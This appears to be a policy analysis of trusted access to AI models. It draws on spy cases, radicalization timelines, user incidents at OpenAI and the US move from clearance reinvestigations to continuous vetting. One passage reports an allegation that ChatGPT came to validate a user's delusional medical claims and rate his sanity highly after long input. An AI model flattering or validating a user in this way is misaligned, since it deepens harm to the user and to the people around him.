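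None of these checks exposed the spying. Herbig and Wiskoff explain that background investigations are designed to judge whether someone is reliable, and that catching a spy takes different questions and methods. That is fair, but Conrad and Hall had money they couldn't easily explain, and a more suspicious investigator might have pursued it. However, 68 percent of spies who began after 1990 received no payment, so there was no unexplained income to find.

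Boone's review is the best evidence here for expiry, because it suggests that a review can prevent harm even when it fails to detect bad intent. He lost his access because of his debts, although the investigators did not know he was selling secrets. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998, so without the review he might have kept his access for another eight years.

We can't use these cases to estimate how likely a typical review is to catch a spy, because Herbig and Wiskoff chose them to illustrate spies who had got past the checks. Their data would also omit spies who lost access after a review but were never discovered, and people who decided not to spy because a review was coming.

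Formal reviews also failed to stop the three best-known American spies of the period. John Walker had been convicted of burglary as a teenager before he joined the Navy, which at the time often took young offenders as an alternative to jail. He sold the Soviets secret codes and other documents for 17 years and recruited his brother, his son and a friend. His former wife, Barbara Walker, had known for years and had once gone with him to leave material for the Soviets to collect. She reported him to the FBI in 1984.

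Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators eventually noticed that he made large bank deposits after meeting with a Soviet diplomat. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied on and off from 1979 to 2001 and never took a polygraph for the bureau. The FBI identified him using a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer.

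Ames's record is evidence that a polygraph is a poor test of intent, but Hanssen's tells us nothing either way because the FBI never polygraphed him. In both cases, as in Walker's, the decisive information came from outside the routine checks.

### What colleagues noticed

Colleagues sometimes knew things that a formal review would have missed. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, told friends in 1983 that he was unhappy and might hurt himself, and he asked his supervisors to take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, and they suggested psychiatric counseling instead. Carney began crossing into East Berlin, where intelligence agents befriended him, and he gave them secrets for the next six years.

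Teixeira's colleagues saw him taking notes on classified material, and his supervisors warned him more than once about looking at intelligence he didn't need for his work. An Air Force investigation later found that some people in his unit had known about this and failed to report it fully. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following year.

Carney and Teixeira had each given their superiors a specific reason to review their access long before any scheduled check. But it's easy to overstate this in hindsight, because people search their memories for warning signs after an arrest, and nobody counts the colleagues who took suspicious notes and leaked nothing.

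People are also reluctant to report each other. Herbig cites a 1994 opinion poll in which half of Americans said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and half said they would first try to persuade the colleague to stop. In later research, people said they would report behavior that was serious and clearly connected to security, such as taking classified papers home. Heavy drinking or a failing marriage seemed less relevant to them.

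Still, some colleagues do speak up. Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, passed intelligence reports to the local authorities to help his businesses. His co-workers and supervisors grew suspicious after noticing a series of security lapses, and he was caught.

Research on corporate insiders has produced similar findings. Herbig summarizes a 2006 study in which Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared spies with employees who sabotaged their employers' computer systems. In most cases, stressful events, including punishment by the employer, contributed to the offense. Worrying behavior was often visible beforehand, and many organizations had ignored or failed to notice broken rules. In many cases, the insider's computer activity could have alerted the organization.

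The last of these findings is the most useful for an AI company. The company rarely meets its users, but it sees what they ask its models to do, and employers can report problems with their own staff. The self-employed researcher has no colleagues or supervisor to notice a change in her, so the company would have to rely more on how she uses the model and on repeated checks.

### When a review makes things worse

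The prospect of a review can push someone into the offense it's meant to prevent. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at Northrop, a defense company, with access to documents about stealth aircraft. His marriage had failed, his debts were growing, and his five-year reinvestigation was coming up. He feared that investigators would discover the debts and he would lose his clearance and job. To raise money, he tried to sell documents to the Soviets, but the FBI intercepted him.

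Edward Lee Howard turned against the CIA after a check had worked as intended. The agency had promised him a post in Moscow, but fired him after he failed a polygraph and his drug use and heavy drinking came to light. He took revenge by spying for the Soviet Union, and in 1985 he escaped FBI surveillance and defected.

Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, retired when he lost his access in 2011. He took sensitive data about the network that controls military satellites and later sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese buyer. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at the defense company Lockheed, was unhappy with the terms of his retirement in 1989. He took classified Navy documents when he left and later offered to sell them for $100,000.

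The pattern extends beyond espionage. According to Herbig's summary, a 2009 study by Shaw, Fischer and Rose concluded that insiders often choose the time of their departure to steal from or damage an organization, most often when it forces them out but also when they leave voluntarily.

How an organization treats insiders may affect whether they turn. William Kampiles resigned from the CIA in 1977 after less than a year, having been told his work was poor. He then sold the Soviets a spy satellite manual for $3,000. He later told Project Slammer interviewers that it might have helped if someone from outside his office had asked him what was wrong and offered help. Kampiles had an obvious interest in blaming others, but such a conversation would have taken the CIA little effort.

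Trusted access to AI is safer than a security clearance in one respect, because a user who is about to lose it can't take the model away and sell it. But a user who knows her trusted status ends on Friday could spend the week collecting exploits. A company could reduce this risk by reviewing users at unpredictable times. Herbig and Wiskoff cite research on military clearances that favored random reinvestigations over predictable ones.

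A company could also tell users which problems would end their access and which would not. Cavanagh turned to espionage because he assumed he would lose his clearance over his debts, though no investigator had yet asked about them.

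## How long radicalization takes, and what an AI company could see of it

Records of espionage usually date a spy's first offense but not the change of mind that led to it. Researchers have tried to date both for terrorists, and their results give some idea of how long an AI company would have to notice that a trusted user was changing.

*The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018), by START, a terrorism research center led by the University of Maryland, defines radicalization as the process of adopting an ideology that promotes violence for political, economic, religious or social goals. By this definition, a person can radicalize fully without hurting anyone. McCauley and Moskalenko's *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (2008) treats radicalization as a matter of degree, with beliefs, feelings and behavior all becoming more extreme. It describes a movement as a pyramid,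 with many sympathizers at the base and a few violent people at the top.

Suppose a penetration tester with trusted access believes that oil companies deserve to have their pipelines sabotaged. She may hold that opinion for forty years while doing honest work, and she becomes a danger only if she starts planning to use the model against a pipeline.

Most people with extreme opinions never take part in terrorist violence. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence* describes a comparison of 206 jihadist and right-wing extremists in Europe and North America, half of whom had taken part in such violence. The researchers argue that earlier work paid too little attention to what holds people back. The even split helps them compare violent and nonviolent extremists, but it doesn't reflect the share of all extremists who turn violent, which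 is far below half.

A steady job may help keep people from radicalizing. According to START's *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Radicalization (EADR)*, employment tends to bring good social relationships and takes up time that might otherwise go into extremism. If so, trusted professionals should be safer than average while employed and somewhat less safe after losing their jobs.

### Months or years

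Some of the most detailed timings come from *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories of American “Homegrown” Al Qaeda-Inspired...* (2016), by Jytte Klausen of Brandeis University. Klausen used court records, online posts, press profiles and interviews with relatives to assemble biographies of 135 people who had become jihadists while living in the United States. Trained coders noted when each person first showed an interest in jihadist ideology, and when they were arrested, died or left to join a foreign group.

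The median was 50 months. A quarter of the group took more than seven years, and the quickest quarter typically took one or two.

Elton Simpson had held jihadist views for close to a decade when he and another man attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. The authorities had arrested him in 2010 over a plan to join al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, and a court had given him three years' probation for lying to the FBI about it. The FBI had known about him for five years, but it still didn't think he posed an imminent threat and could not tell when he would act.

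People who started later seem to have radicalized much faster. The median was 64 months for the 80 people who began before 2010 and 18.5 months for the 55 who began in 2010 or later. Klausen's explanations include recruitment through social media and the Islamic State's policy of accepting nearly any volunteer.

Those explanations are plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the change. A study published in 2016 could include someone who became interested in 1996 and took seven years, but not someone who became interested in 2012 and took just as long. Quicker policing also shortens the measured time, because an arrest ends it.

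START's own database, PIRUS (Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States), covers a wider range of people. It goes back to 1948 and includes far-right, far-left and single-issue extremists as well as Islamists. In the data up to 2013, the timing is known for 597 people. About 18 percent took a year or less from the first evidence of radicalization to their public exposure as extremists, 43 percent took between one and five years, and 40 percent took longer. Far-right extremists varied more in their timing than the rest, with 48 percent taking five years or more and 22 percent taking a year or less. The timing is missing for about 60 percent of the people in the database, so these shares are rough.

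It is hard to tell whether the internet has shortened radicalization. START found that American foreign fighters, people who left or tried to leave for a war abroad, took about 18 months on average to radicalize in 2005 and 13 months in 2016. START calls the evidence preliminary, and the average rose and fell from year to year. The brief includes only 116 people over those twelve years whose sole aim was to fight abroad, so each yearly average is probably based on about ten cases.

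The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) gives the same two numbers as the average for radicalization in general, then says it can now happen within weeks. The institute's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026) instead gives 16 months in 2002 and "a few months today". Some people probably radicalize within weeks now, but these figures are poor evidence that this is typical. They also come from a discussion of children and teenagers, and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue does not admit anyone under 18.

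People who radicalize alone online don't seem to do so quickly, either. In later Brandeis data, the median time from first sign to final act was about 24 months for 299 American and British jihadists. It was 36 months for 21 violent "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners), all of whom acted alone. With so few incels, the difference could be due to chance.

### How these times compare with review dates

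As with the spies, the chance that a scheduled review falls within a period of change is the length of the period divided by the interval between reviews, up to 100 percent. The table shows the results for Klausen's figures.

| Period | Typical length | Review every year | Every five years | Every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interest to final act or arrest, everyone | 50 months | 100% | 83% | 42% |
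| The same, for those who began before 2010 | 64 months | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| The same, for those who began in 2010 or later | 18.5 months | 100% | 31% | 15% |
| Open extremism to making plans, for those who began in 2010 or later | 6.25 months | 52% | 10% | 5% |

The last row matters most for an AI company, because for much of the longer periods the person is reading, watching videos and arguing, and a reviewer would find only opinions. Klausen's six-month figure covers the time from the first open signs of extremism to when the person starts making plans. It excludes the slowest tenth of the group, so the true figure is a little longer. A yearly review would have about an even chance of falling within that time, and a five-year review would usually miss it.

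Misusing a model might take even less time. Women in Klausen's study typically passed through this phase in four months, compared with twelve for men. She suggests this is because their first offense, such as traveling abroad to marry a fighter, was often less demanding. A user who already has trusted access, a laptop and the necessary skills also has very little left to arrange.

A review done while someone is radicalizing can still miss it. Ahmad Abousamra, who grew up near Boston, started watching al-Qaeda videos at 15, in 1996. Over the next decade he traveled to Pakistan and Yemen looking for a group to join, and in December 2006 he graduated with a degree in computer science. He later joined the Islamic State and allegedly helped to build its online propaganda operation. A company that checked his identity and qualifications in 2007 would have confirmed both.

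### The signs, and who saw them

Klausen also tested whether the signs of radicalization come in a fixed order. She took a four-stage model that two New York police analysts had published in 2007, attached 24 observable behaviors to it, and checked when each one appeared in the biographies.

A person who radicalizes typically looks for information and new religious authorities, then changes their way of life and begins to denounce other Muslims as insufficiently pious. Next they spend most of their time with a few people who think the same way, start to talk about taking action, and finally prepare for it. People almost always spent time with other extremists before they talked about taking action. Women were a partial exception, since they often radicalized in private.

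Fourteen of the 24 behaviors appeared at the point the model predicted, but no behavior appeared in every biography. Dropping out of work or education was common but happened at random points in the process. So if the researcher with trusted access lost her main client, that could be a reason to ask what she now needs the access for, but it would be weak evidence of how her opinions were changing.

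Like the studies of spies, this one had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people found a strict new preacher, quarreled with their parents, and made zealous friends, but then did nothing illegal.

Other people often know about an attacker's intention or grievance before an attack, especially when the attacker has nobody to conspire with. Gill, Horgan and Deckert's 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists found that 64 percent had told family or friends what they intended to do. In 82 percent of cases, somebody knew about the grievance behind it. But people don't always report what they know, and Klausen found that many families misread or ignored the signs. Two in five of the offenders Klausen studied came from Christian homes, where parents who knew little about Islam could mistake extremism for ordinary piety.

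An AI company might see the questions a user asks while radicalizing, but it would not see the user's friends. *Terrorism and the internet*, a review of research on online radicalization, summarizes a study by Gill and colleagues of 227 terrorists based in the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2013. The study found evidence of related online activity for 61 percent of them and of online preparation for an attack for 32 percent. In a later set of 231 American supporters of the Islamic State, 92 percent left some online trace. These people used websites and social media. Conversations with chatbots may reveal more, since people tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

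Careful plotters, however, are likely to avoid planning where the company can see them. START counted 20 people who had used social media to plan, finance or carry out a domestic attack. Only two of them succeeded, compared with 36 percent of the 114 plotters who had stayed off social media. Twenty is a small sample, but the difference is plausible because the police can read public posts. A trusted user who knows that the company reads flagged conversations has the same reason to plan somewhere else.

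### Why a list of risk factors is not enough

Research gives little support to the idea that a company could spot trouble earlier from facts about the person. *Radicalization to Violence*, another START paper, notes that previous work had identified many psychological, emotional, material and group influences, but had not shown that any one of them alone leads to extremist behavior. Wolfowicz and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies found that social and demographic characteristics had some of the smallest effects.

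Some factors predict violence better. START found that extremists were significantly more likely to attempt or commit violence if they had a criminal record from before they radicalized, or if they belonged to a small, closed group. But this compares extremists with one another, so it doesn't show that a burglary conviction at 19 is much help in predicting whether a 40-year-old security engineer will become an extremist. In Klausen's group, people with a criminal record took a median of 64 months to act, compared with 39 for the rest.

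START also found that most American extremists came from middle-class backgrounds and had at least some college education, and that those on the far right often radicalized later in life. A large share of security professionals fit that description. Nearly everyone flagged by a screen based on it would be harmless.

The company would do better to look for plans than for beliefs. If a user approved for malware analysis asks how to take a particular water plant offline, the question is worth a person's attention, whatever the user's politics.

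### The user in *Doe v. OpenAI*

In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe filed a sworn account, *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), of how her former boyfriend had changed while using ChatGPT. Its claims are allegations, though she attached copies of many of the emails she describes. The former boyfriend was a paying customer with no special access. His case isn't radicalization in START's sense, because he had adopted no violent ideology, but the declaration is an unusually full record of a user getting worse in ways the company had several chances to see.

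According to Doe, he became convinced in 2025 that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea with ChatGPT's help and was about to upend the medical industry. In July she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and get an outside opinion. He answered that it used to call him "metabolically broken" but now accepted his findings and scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He said the change came from thousands of hours of consistent input.

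If he described this correctly, what he fed the model had come to determine its assessment of him. A company that let a model decide how far to trust a user based on their long history together would be exposed to the same problem.

Doe alleges that he also had ChatGPT write psychological reports about her, which he sent to her friends and colleagues. In late August OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons". On August 28 it rejected his appeal and told him it would not consider any more. A day later it restored the account, told him the deactivation had been a mistake, and apologized.

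It may well have been a mistake. He wrote constantly about breathing, and he suspected that the word "aerosolized" had set off the alarm. But a reviewer who checks only whether a user is making a weapon can correctly clear him and still miss that he is unwell and fixated on a particular woman.

His emails to OpenAI's safety team contained further hints. When he still couldn't reach his paid features, a support agent asked for a screen recording of him logging in. He replied that this was a matter of life or death, demanded a phone call, and attached a long list of papers. He said he was writing them so fast that he had no time to read them. Doe also produced a screenshot of his account that included chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The second title fits his theory that mothers with sleep apnea were starving unborn babies of oxygen, but the titles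 don't show what the chats contained.

On November 13, 2025, Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She identified him, described seven months of harassment, and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve his data. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the matter. She alleges that OpenAI took no action and that he kept his access.

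By her account, the threats then got worse. On December 31 he left a voicemail warning that she might not walk away with her legs intact, and on January 6 he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" She understands that the police arrested him that month and that a court ordered his release on April 8.

In an email from July 2025, he dated his fear for his life to February 2022. So the whole process took nearly four years, but the threat to her legs came only four months after the account was restored. The jihadists Klausen studied followed a similar pattern, with a long, slow beginning and a short final stage.

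### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI explained that an automated system had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

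CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had considered a referral. About a dozen of them debated the case, according to a Wall Street Journal story that The Standard summarizes. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account today. The news report *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* adds that the shooter had another account besides the one OpenAI banned.

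### What a check would have found

OpenAI would have learned nothing useful about Doe's former boyfriend from a scheduled identity check, because he was the same man in November as in July and would have passed with the same passport.

Checking whether he was still working might have done better. Doe recalls in one of her emails that he had been an expert network engineer, so he could once have been a plausible applicant for trusted access. By the summer of 2025 he was spending his time on theories about breathing. If a company had asked him then for a current client or employer, he might have had none to name and would have lost his trusted status, much as the Army spy David Boone lost his access over his debts.

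Of these cases, only in Tumbler Ridge could an identity check have made a difference. Ordinary ChatGPT accounts do not require a government ID, so a banned user can try again with another email address. If OpenAI had checked IDs at signup and compared them with those of people it had banned, it might have recognized the shooter. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person should give its trusted access program some of this protection, and repeating the check every year would add little.

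Monitoring of conversations, by contrast, raised an alarm in both cases. At Tumbler Ridge it did so more than seven months before the attack, longer than the six months Klausen's later group typically took to go from open extremism to making plans. If anything failed, it was the decision that followed. But both cases are known because of what happened next, and OpenAI has presumably banned many other people for violent content who never hurt anyone.

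A company should require less evidence to withdraw trusted access than to call the police, because a mistaken withdrawal does much less harm. A mistaken police referral can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door, while a mistaken withdrawal means that a security researcher loses some work and has to appeal. The evidence OpenAI had in June 2025 was enough to close an ordinary account, so it would also have been enough to end trusted status.

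Monitoring covers only what people type into the monitored account. The researcher might use her trusted account only for exploits and confide her anger to a different chatbot or to her sister.

The sister may therefore be the better source, and Doe's letter was a warning of this kind. A company with a trusted access program could treat such a report as an event trigger and pause the most dangerous capabilities for a few days while a person reads the recent conversations. It should not treat the report as proof, because former partners, rivals and dismissed employees sometimes lie, and they would have more reason to if a single email could end someone's access.

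## Security clearances: from fixed-date reinvestigation to continuous vetting

For decades the US government re-examined people with security clearances on fixed dates. Since 2018 it has been replacing those reviews with automated record checks that run throughout the year. The change affects more than four million people, so it is a useful precedent for AI companies. However, the government has measured the results badly.

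### How periodic reinvestigation worked

A person who needs a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about their life, an investigator checks the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether to trust them with secrets. Periodic reinvestigations repeated these steps for as long as the person stayed in a job that required the clearance. The Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* gives the interval as five years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for a Secret one. Rules from 2012 had set it at five years for both, but the government put off the change for Secret clearances, according to *Personnel Vetting* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

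The investigator checked records of credit, criminal activity and foreign travel, among other things. For Top Secret holders, investigators traditionally also interviewed the person and people who knew them, such as colleagues and neighbors. The adjudicator then applied written guidelines on subjects such as criminal conduct, drinking and drug use. An investigation with gaps could still meet the government's quality standard if the investigator explained that the missing information was impossible to get or that reasonable efforts to get it had failed.

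People whose reinvestigations were overdue usually kept their access to classified information until the government reinvestigated them. The delay was more likely to hurt them when they changed jobs. In ClearanceJobs' *How Security Clearance Reform Makes All of Government More Efficient* (2024), Matt Eanes, who ran the office managing the reform, describes people who left the military or government with a reinvestigation pending. Their last investigation was too old, which made it harder to move to another trusted job.

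So the best-known example of time-limited trust required periodic re-verification, but clearances did not expire when it was overdue. That was probably wise, since if they had lapsed on the due date, the government would have sent home many loyal staff because its investigators were behind.

### The backlog

In April 2018, about 725,000 background investigations were waiting to be completed. These included overdue reviews of clearance holders and initial investigations of people who did not yet have a clearance. A senator told a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) that getting a Top Secret clearance had taken about two years on average during the backlog.

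Reviews at fixed dates create a lot of work even when nothing has gone wrong. About 4.1 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2018. Reinvestigating all of them every ten years would take 410,000 investigations a year, and every five years would take 820,000, minus those for people who left before their review was due. Eanes says the government vets around 400,000 new hires a year. Reviews could therefore require as many investigations as new hires, and they competed for the same investigators.

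By March 2021 the backlog was down to about 210,000. Officials credited this partly to two sets of emergency measures, from June 2018 and February 2020. The second let an agency count some people as having met the reinvestigation requirement without a reinvestigation if it had enrolled them in automated checks. Some of the improvement came from dropping reviews, so the fall in the backlog doesn't show how much faster investigators had become.

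An AI company could re-verify a thousand trusted users by hand, but with a million it would face the government's problem and would be tempted to make each review too quick to find anything.

### Why the government changed course

Cost was one reason for the reform, and the long gap between reviews was another. On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, who worked for a Navy contractor, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had received a Secret clearance in 2008, so on a ten-year schedule his next review was still years away. Police had arrested him twice since he received the clearance, once for firing a gun in his apartment. About six weeks before the attack, he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. Inquiries ordered by the Defense Department and the White House recommended more frequent automated checks between reinvestigations.

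Such checks might well have revealed the arrests. They would have been less likely to reveal the more alarming sign, the conversation in Rhode Island, which did not lead to an arrest. Local police reported that conversation to the Navy, but nobody acted on the report.

The government first tried automated checks on a limited scale. In December 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy, told more than 70 agencies to run two of them, a credit check and an FBI criminal history check. Each agency had to cover at least 5 percent of its staff eligible for Top Secret information, while continuing ordinary reinvestigations. The arrangement continued through fiscal year 2019.

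In the trial, the same people went through both kinds of check, so officials could have compared what each one found and how much earlier the automated one found it. ODNI collected figures from some agencies on how many problems the checks flagged and what happened next. But GAO found that ODNI had not analyzed them, so the trial produced no official hit rate.

In March 2018, before anyone had made that comparison, the government launched a wider reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which has gone through several stages. It includes continuous vetting, in which automated systems check records on an ongoing basis and people assess the resulting alerts.

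| Stage | Automated checks | Periodic reinvestigation |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, from December 2016 | Credit and criminal history, for a sample of staff | Continues as before |
| Trusted Workforce 1.25 | Clearance eligibility, terrorism, criminal activity | Agencies can defer it |
| Trusted Workforce 1.5 | The same three, plus foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, credit and public records | Continuous vetting counts as meeting the requirement |
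| Trusted Workforce 2.0 | Full continuous vetting | Continuous vetting replaces it |

ODNI published the requirements for stage 1.5 in February 2020, realized that many agencies could not meet them, and added an easier stage, 1.25, the following January. People with clearances are now at stage 1.5, and officials expect to move them to 2.0 in fiscal year 2028.

### What happens after an arrest

Suppose an engineer at a defense contractor holds a Secret clearance and is arrested for drunk driving. Under the old system he was supposed to report the arrest himself. If he kept quiet and nobody else reported it, the government might not have found out for years.

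Under continuous vetting, the government has already enrolled him, using details such as his name and date of birth from his questionnaire. Computers check those details against some record sources daily and others monthly, so the arrest may come up within a day or take several weeks. In 2021 an agency paid $42 a year per person for the most limited version of the service, not counting the time its own staff spent on the results.

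A match sends an alert to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, or to the security staff of the engineer's own agency. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the next step is to decide whether the alert is valid and worth investigating. An alert about the arrest of another man with the same name should be dismissed at this step.

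If the alert is valid, investigators and adjudicators gather the facts, which might include the police report and the engineer's own account. He may keep his clearance, perhaps with help for a drinking problem, or DCSA may suspend or revoke it. In the vocabulary used for AI companies, the alert is an event trigger, and people still decide whether to revoke the clearance.

Eanes argues that speed also benefits the person under review. One unaddressed incident can turn into dozens over several years, and by the time of a reinvestigation it may be too late to save the job. This is plausible for debt and drinking. Faster vetting could also reduce the kind of fear that drove the Northrop engineer Thomas Cavanagh to try selling secrets before his review, but only if employees believe they will get help if a debt is reported.

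### How many alerts, and what they lead to

By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled everyone in its workforce with a clearance, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal year 2025.

In June 2024 Eanes said that continuous vetting had produced 54,000 alerts so far that year about matters nobody had reported, among 4.4 million enrolled people. That is about one alert for every 80 people, though some people probably had more than one. He said the government would otherwise have learned of these matters three to seven years later. That estimate is reasonable given the reinvestigation schedule, because a problem that arises at a random time goes unreviewed for half the interval on average, which is two and a half years on a five-year schedule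 and five years on a ten-year one, plus any backlog. But it assumes that no colleague, employer or police officer would have reported the problem in the meantime.

Many clearance holders don't report their own problems. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process* gives figures for contractors, about 6 percent of whom had an alert. Of those, 48 percent, or 8,000 people, had not reported the matter beforehand, although the rules required it. Most of the alerts were about criminal conduct or money. AI companies that rely on customers to report changes, as OpenAI does, may have the same problem, because most customers have less to lose by staying silent than clearance holders do.

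The number of alerts is a poor measure of how many people are misbehaving. DCSA handled about 15,000 more alerts in the second quarter of fiscal year 2024. ClearanceJobs' *Clearance Reform Progress Report Shows Improvement on Key Metrics New NBIS Timelines* (2024) attributes the rise to new enrollments and to more reports from employees and security officers.

Agencies also seem to count alerts differently. The Department of Homeland Security told a meeting in September 2026 that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, with an average review time of 13 days, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. It rated 92 percent low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. Its quarterly total was about nine times what Eanes counted across the government in roughly half a year. Homeland Security was presumably counting every alert,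 while Eanes counted only those with new information.

Even 2 percent of 500,000 is 10,000 high-risk alerts in a quarter. But a department gives that rating based on a record, before anyone has shown that the person did something wrong or can't be trusted.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose officials told GAO that fewer than one in a hundred alerts from a criminal records check were relevant to their staff. By April 2021 they had closed only about a quarter of all the alerts they had received. More than half of the CIA's workforce was enrolled at the time, and the agency was having trouble with the quality of its enrollment data, so these figures may reflect an early stage. They still show that a check against millions of records can produce many irrelevant matches.

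The government doesn't regularly publish the outcomes of alerts. The Performance Accountability Council leads the reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) separates alerts about issues somebody had already reported from alerts about new ones. It doesn't show how many alerts proved true or led to someone losing their clearance. Without those numbers, we can't work out the false positive rate or compare continuous vetting with the reviews it replaced.

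### The warrant

Officials have relied on individual cases to show that the system works. In the best-known case, DCSA received an alert on July 31, 2021, about a fugitive warrant for attempted murder and felony assault allegedly committed the day before. DCSA confirmed the alert and told the person's security manager and the police. The police made an arrest, and the person lost access to classified information.

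The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away, so they were presumably on the ten-year schedule for Secret clearances rather than a five-year one. Heather Green, a DCSA official, said there was a high chance the agency would not otherwise have known until that reinvestigation.

DCSA chose this case for its announcement that enrollment was complete, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. The comparison also overstates the benefit of continuous vetting, because a person wanted for attempted murder is likely to come to an employer's attention well within five years, for example by missing work.

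*All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* (Bertuca, 2021) reports a second example from DCSA's director. In January 2021 the agency enrolled someone in continuous vetting and received a terrorism alert three days later. Another part of the government was already investigating the person over suspected plans to target US facilities. The police made an arrest eight years before the person's next scheduled review.

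In both cases another authority already had the information, and the automated check passed it to the people responsible for the clearance. This is valuable because one government office can easily be investigating a person while another trusts them with secrets. But it works only if someone else has noticed the problem first.

### What the auditors found

GAO recommended in 2017 that ODNI develop measures of how well the automated checks were working. ODNI agreed, and officials said they could evaluate the effects once they had a year of data. In 2019 the officials said they would have to wait until the program was fully in place. By March 2021 they were waiting for data from every agency with access to all seven checks, and had no date for finishing. GAO then suggested that Congress consider requiring ODNI to develop the measures.

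ODNI's position has some merit, since early results from an unfinished system can mislead. But in 2019 more than 300,000 people from 26 agencies were already enrolled in all seven checks, which was plenty for an initial evaluation.

The data might not have been good enough anyway. In a separate review of the clearance data that agencies send to ODNI, GAO found more than 60 percent of what it examined unreliable. Of the figures on how long clearances took, 86 percent were wrong, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Processing times are fairly easy to measure, much easier than the number of people who have stopped being trustworthy.

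GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) surveyed 45 federal agencies and a sample of contractors about Trusted Workforce 2.0 and asked whether the reform had changed their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff.

| Effect on managing risk when onboarding staff | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

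These results don't directly measure whether continuous vetting catches people who become a threat after they are cleared. The question was about new staff and the whole reform, which also changed application forms and sped up early decisions. The answers were also opinions, which may not reflect whether agencies are actually safer. Contractors were noticeably less impressed than agencies, perhaps because they often have trouble finding out about the alerts that agencies receive.

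Agencies liked the alerts. At least 31 of the 45 agencies mentioned automated checks when asked about benefits such as lower risk or cost, and the benefit they reported most often overall was up-to-date information about staff.

GAO also found, and DCSA's director confirmed, that not all enrolled personnel were being continuously vetted. By March 2025 the government had enrolled more than 53,700 people who hold what it calls non-sensitive public trust positions, which carry responsibility but don't involve national security. GAO doesn't say how many enrolled people were not being continuously vetted, but it notes elsewhere that agencies vary in how fully they check enrolled people against every source.

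When an automated check silently stops, the person's record still lists them as enrolled, and the lack of alerts looks like good behavior. A missed review is easier to notice under a system of fixed dates, because the file shows when it was due. An AI company that replaced expiry with monitoring would have to test regularly that the monitoring was running, for example by planting a fake alert.

The Performance Accountability Council, which leads the reform, isn't satisfied either. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers April to June, rates progress on risk management as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because of delays in improving continuous vetting. Enrollment had reached 78 percent of the workforce it is meant to cover and 54 percent of the public trust group. The target date for enrolling everyone has moved from March 2026, as given in the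 Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY23 Q4* (2023), to September 2028.

Much of the delay comes from the National Background Investigation Services, a computer system that the Defense Department began building in 2016 and still hasn't finished. In GAO's survey, 42 of the 43 agencies that had to adapt their own systems to the reform said doing so was at least somewhat difficult.

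### The end of reinvestigations, and what stayed

On May 19, 2026, DCSA (2026) announced that contractors with clearances would no longer need periodic reinvestigations. Instead, they must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, counted from the date of their last one, whatever their level of clearance.

At the end of June, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations to agencies as well, with a few exceptions. By then the government was hardly using them. The number scheduled fell from 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 73 in the third quarter of 2026.

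The government used to reinvestigate people with a Secret clearance every ten years and have them answer its questions again each time. Under the new rule, it no longer schedules reinvestigations, but it asks the questions every five years.

Executive Gov reports that, according to DCSA, current details improve the automated checks and reduce delays caused by looking for people or checking outdated information. Searching court records under a woman's former surname, or in a state she left six years ago, could miss a relevant record.

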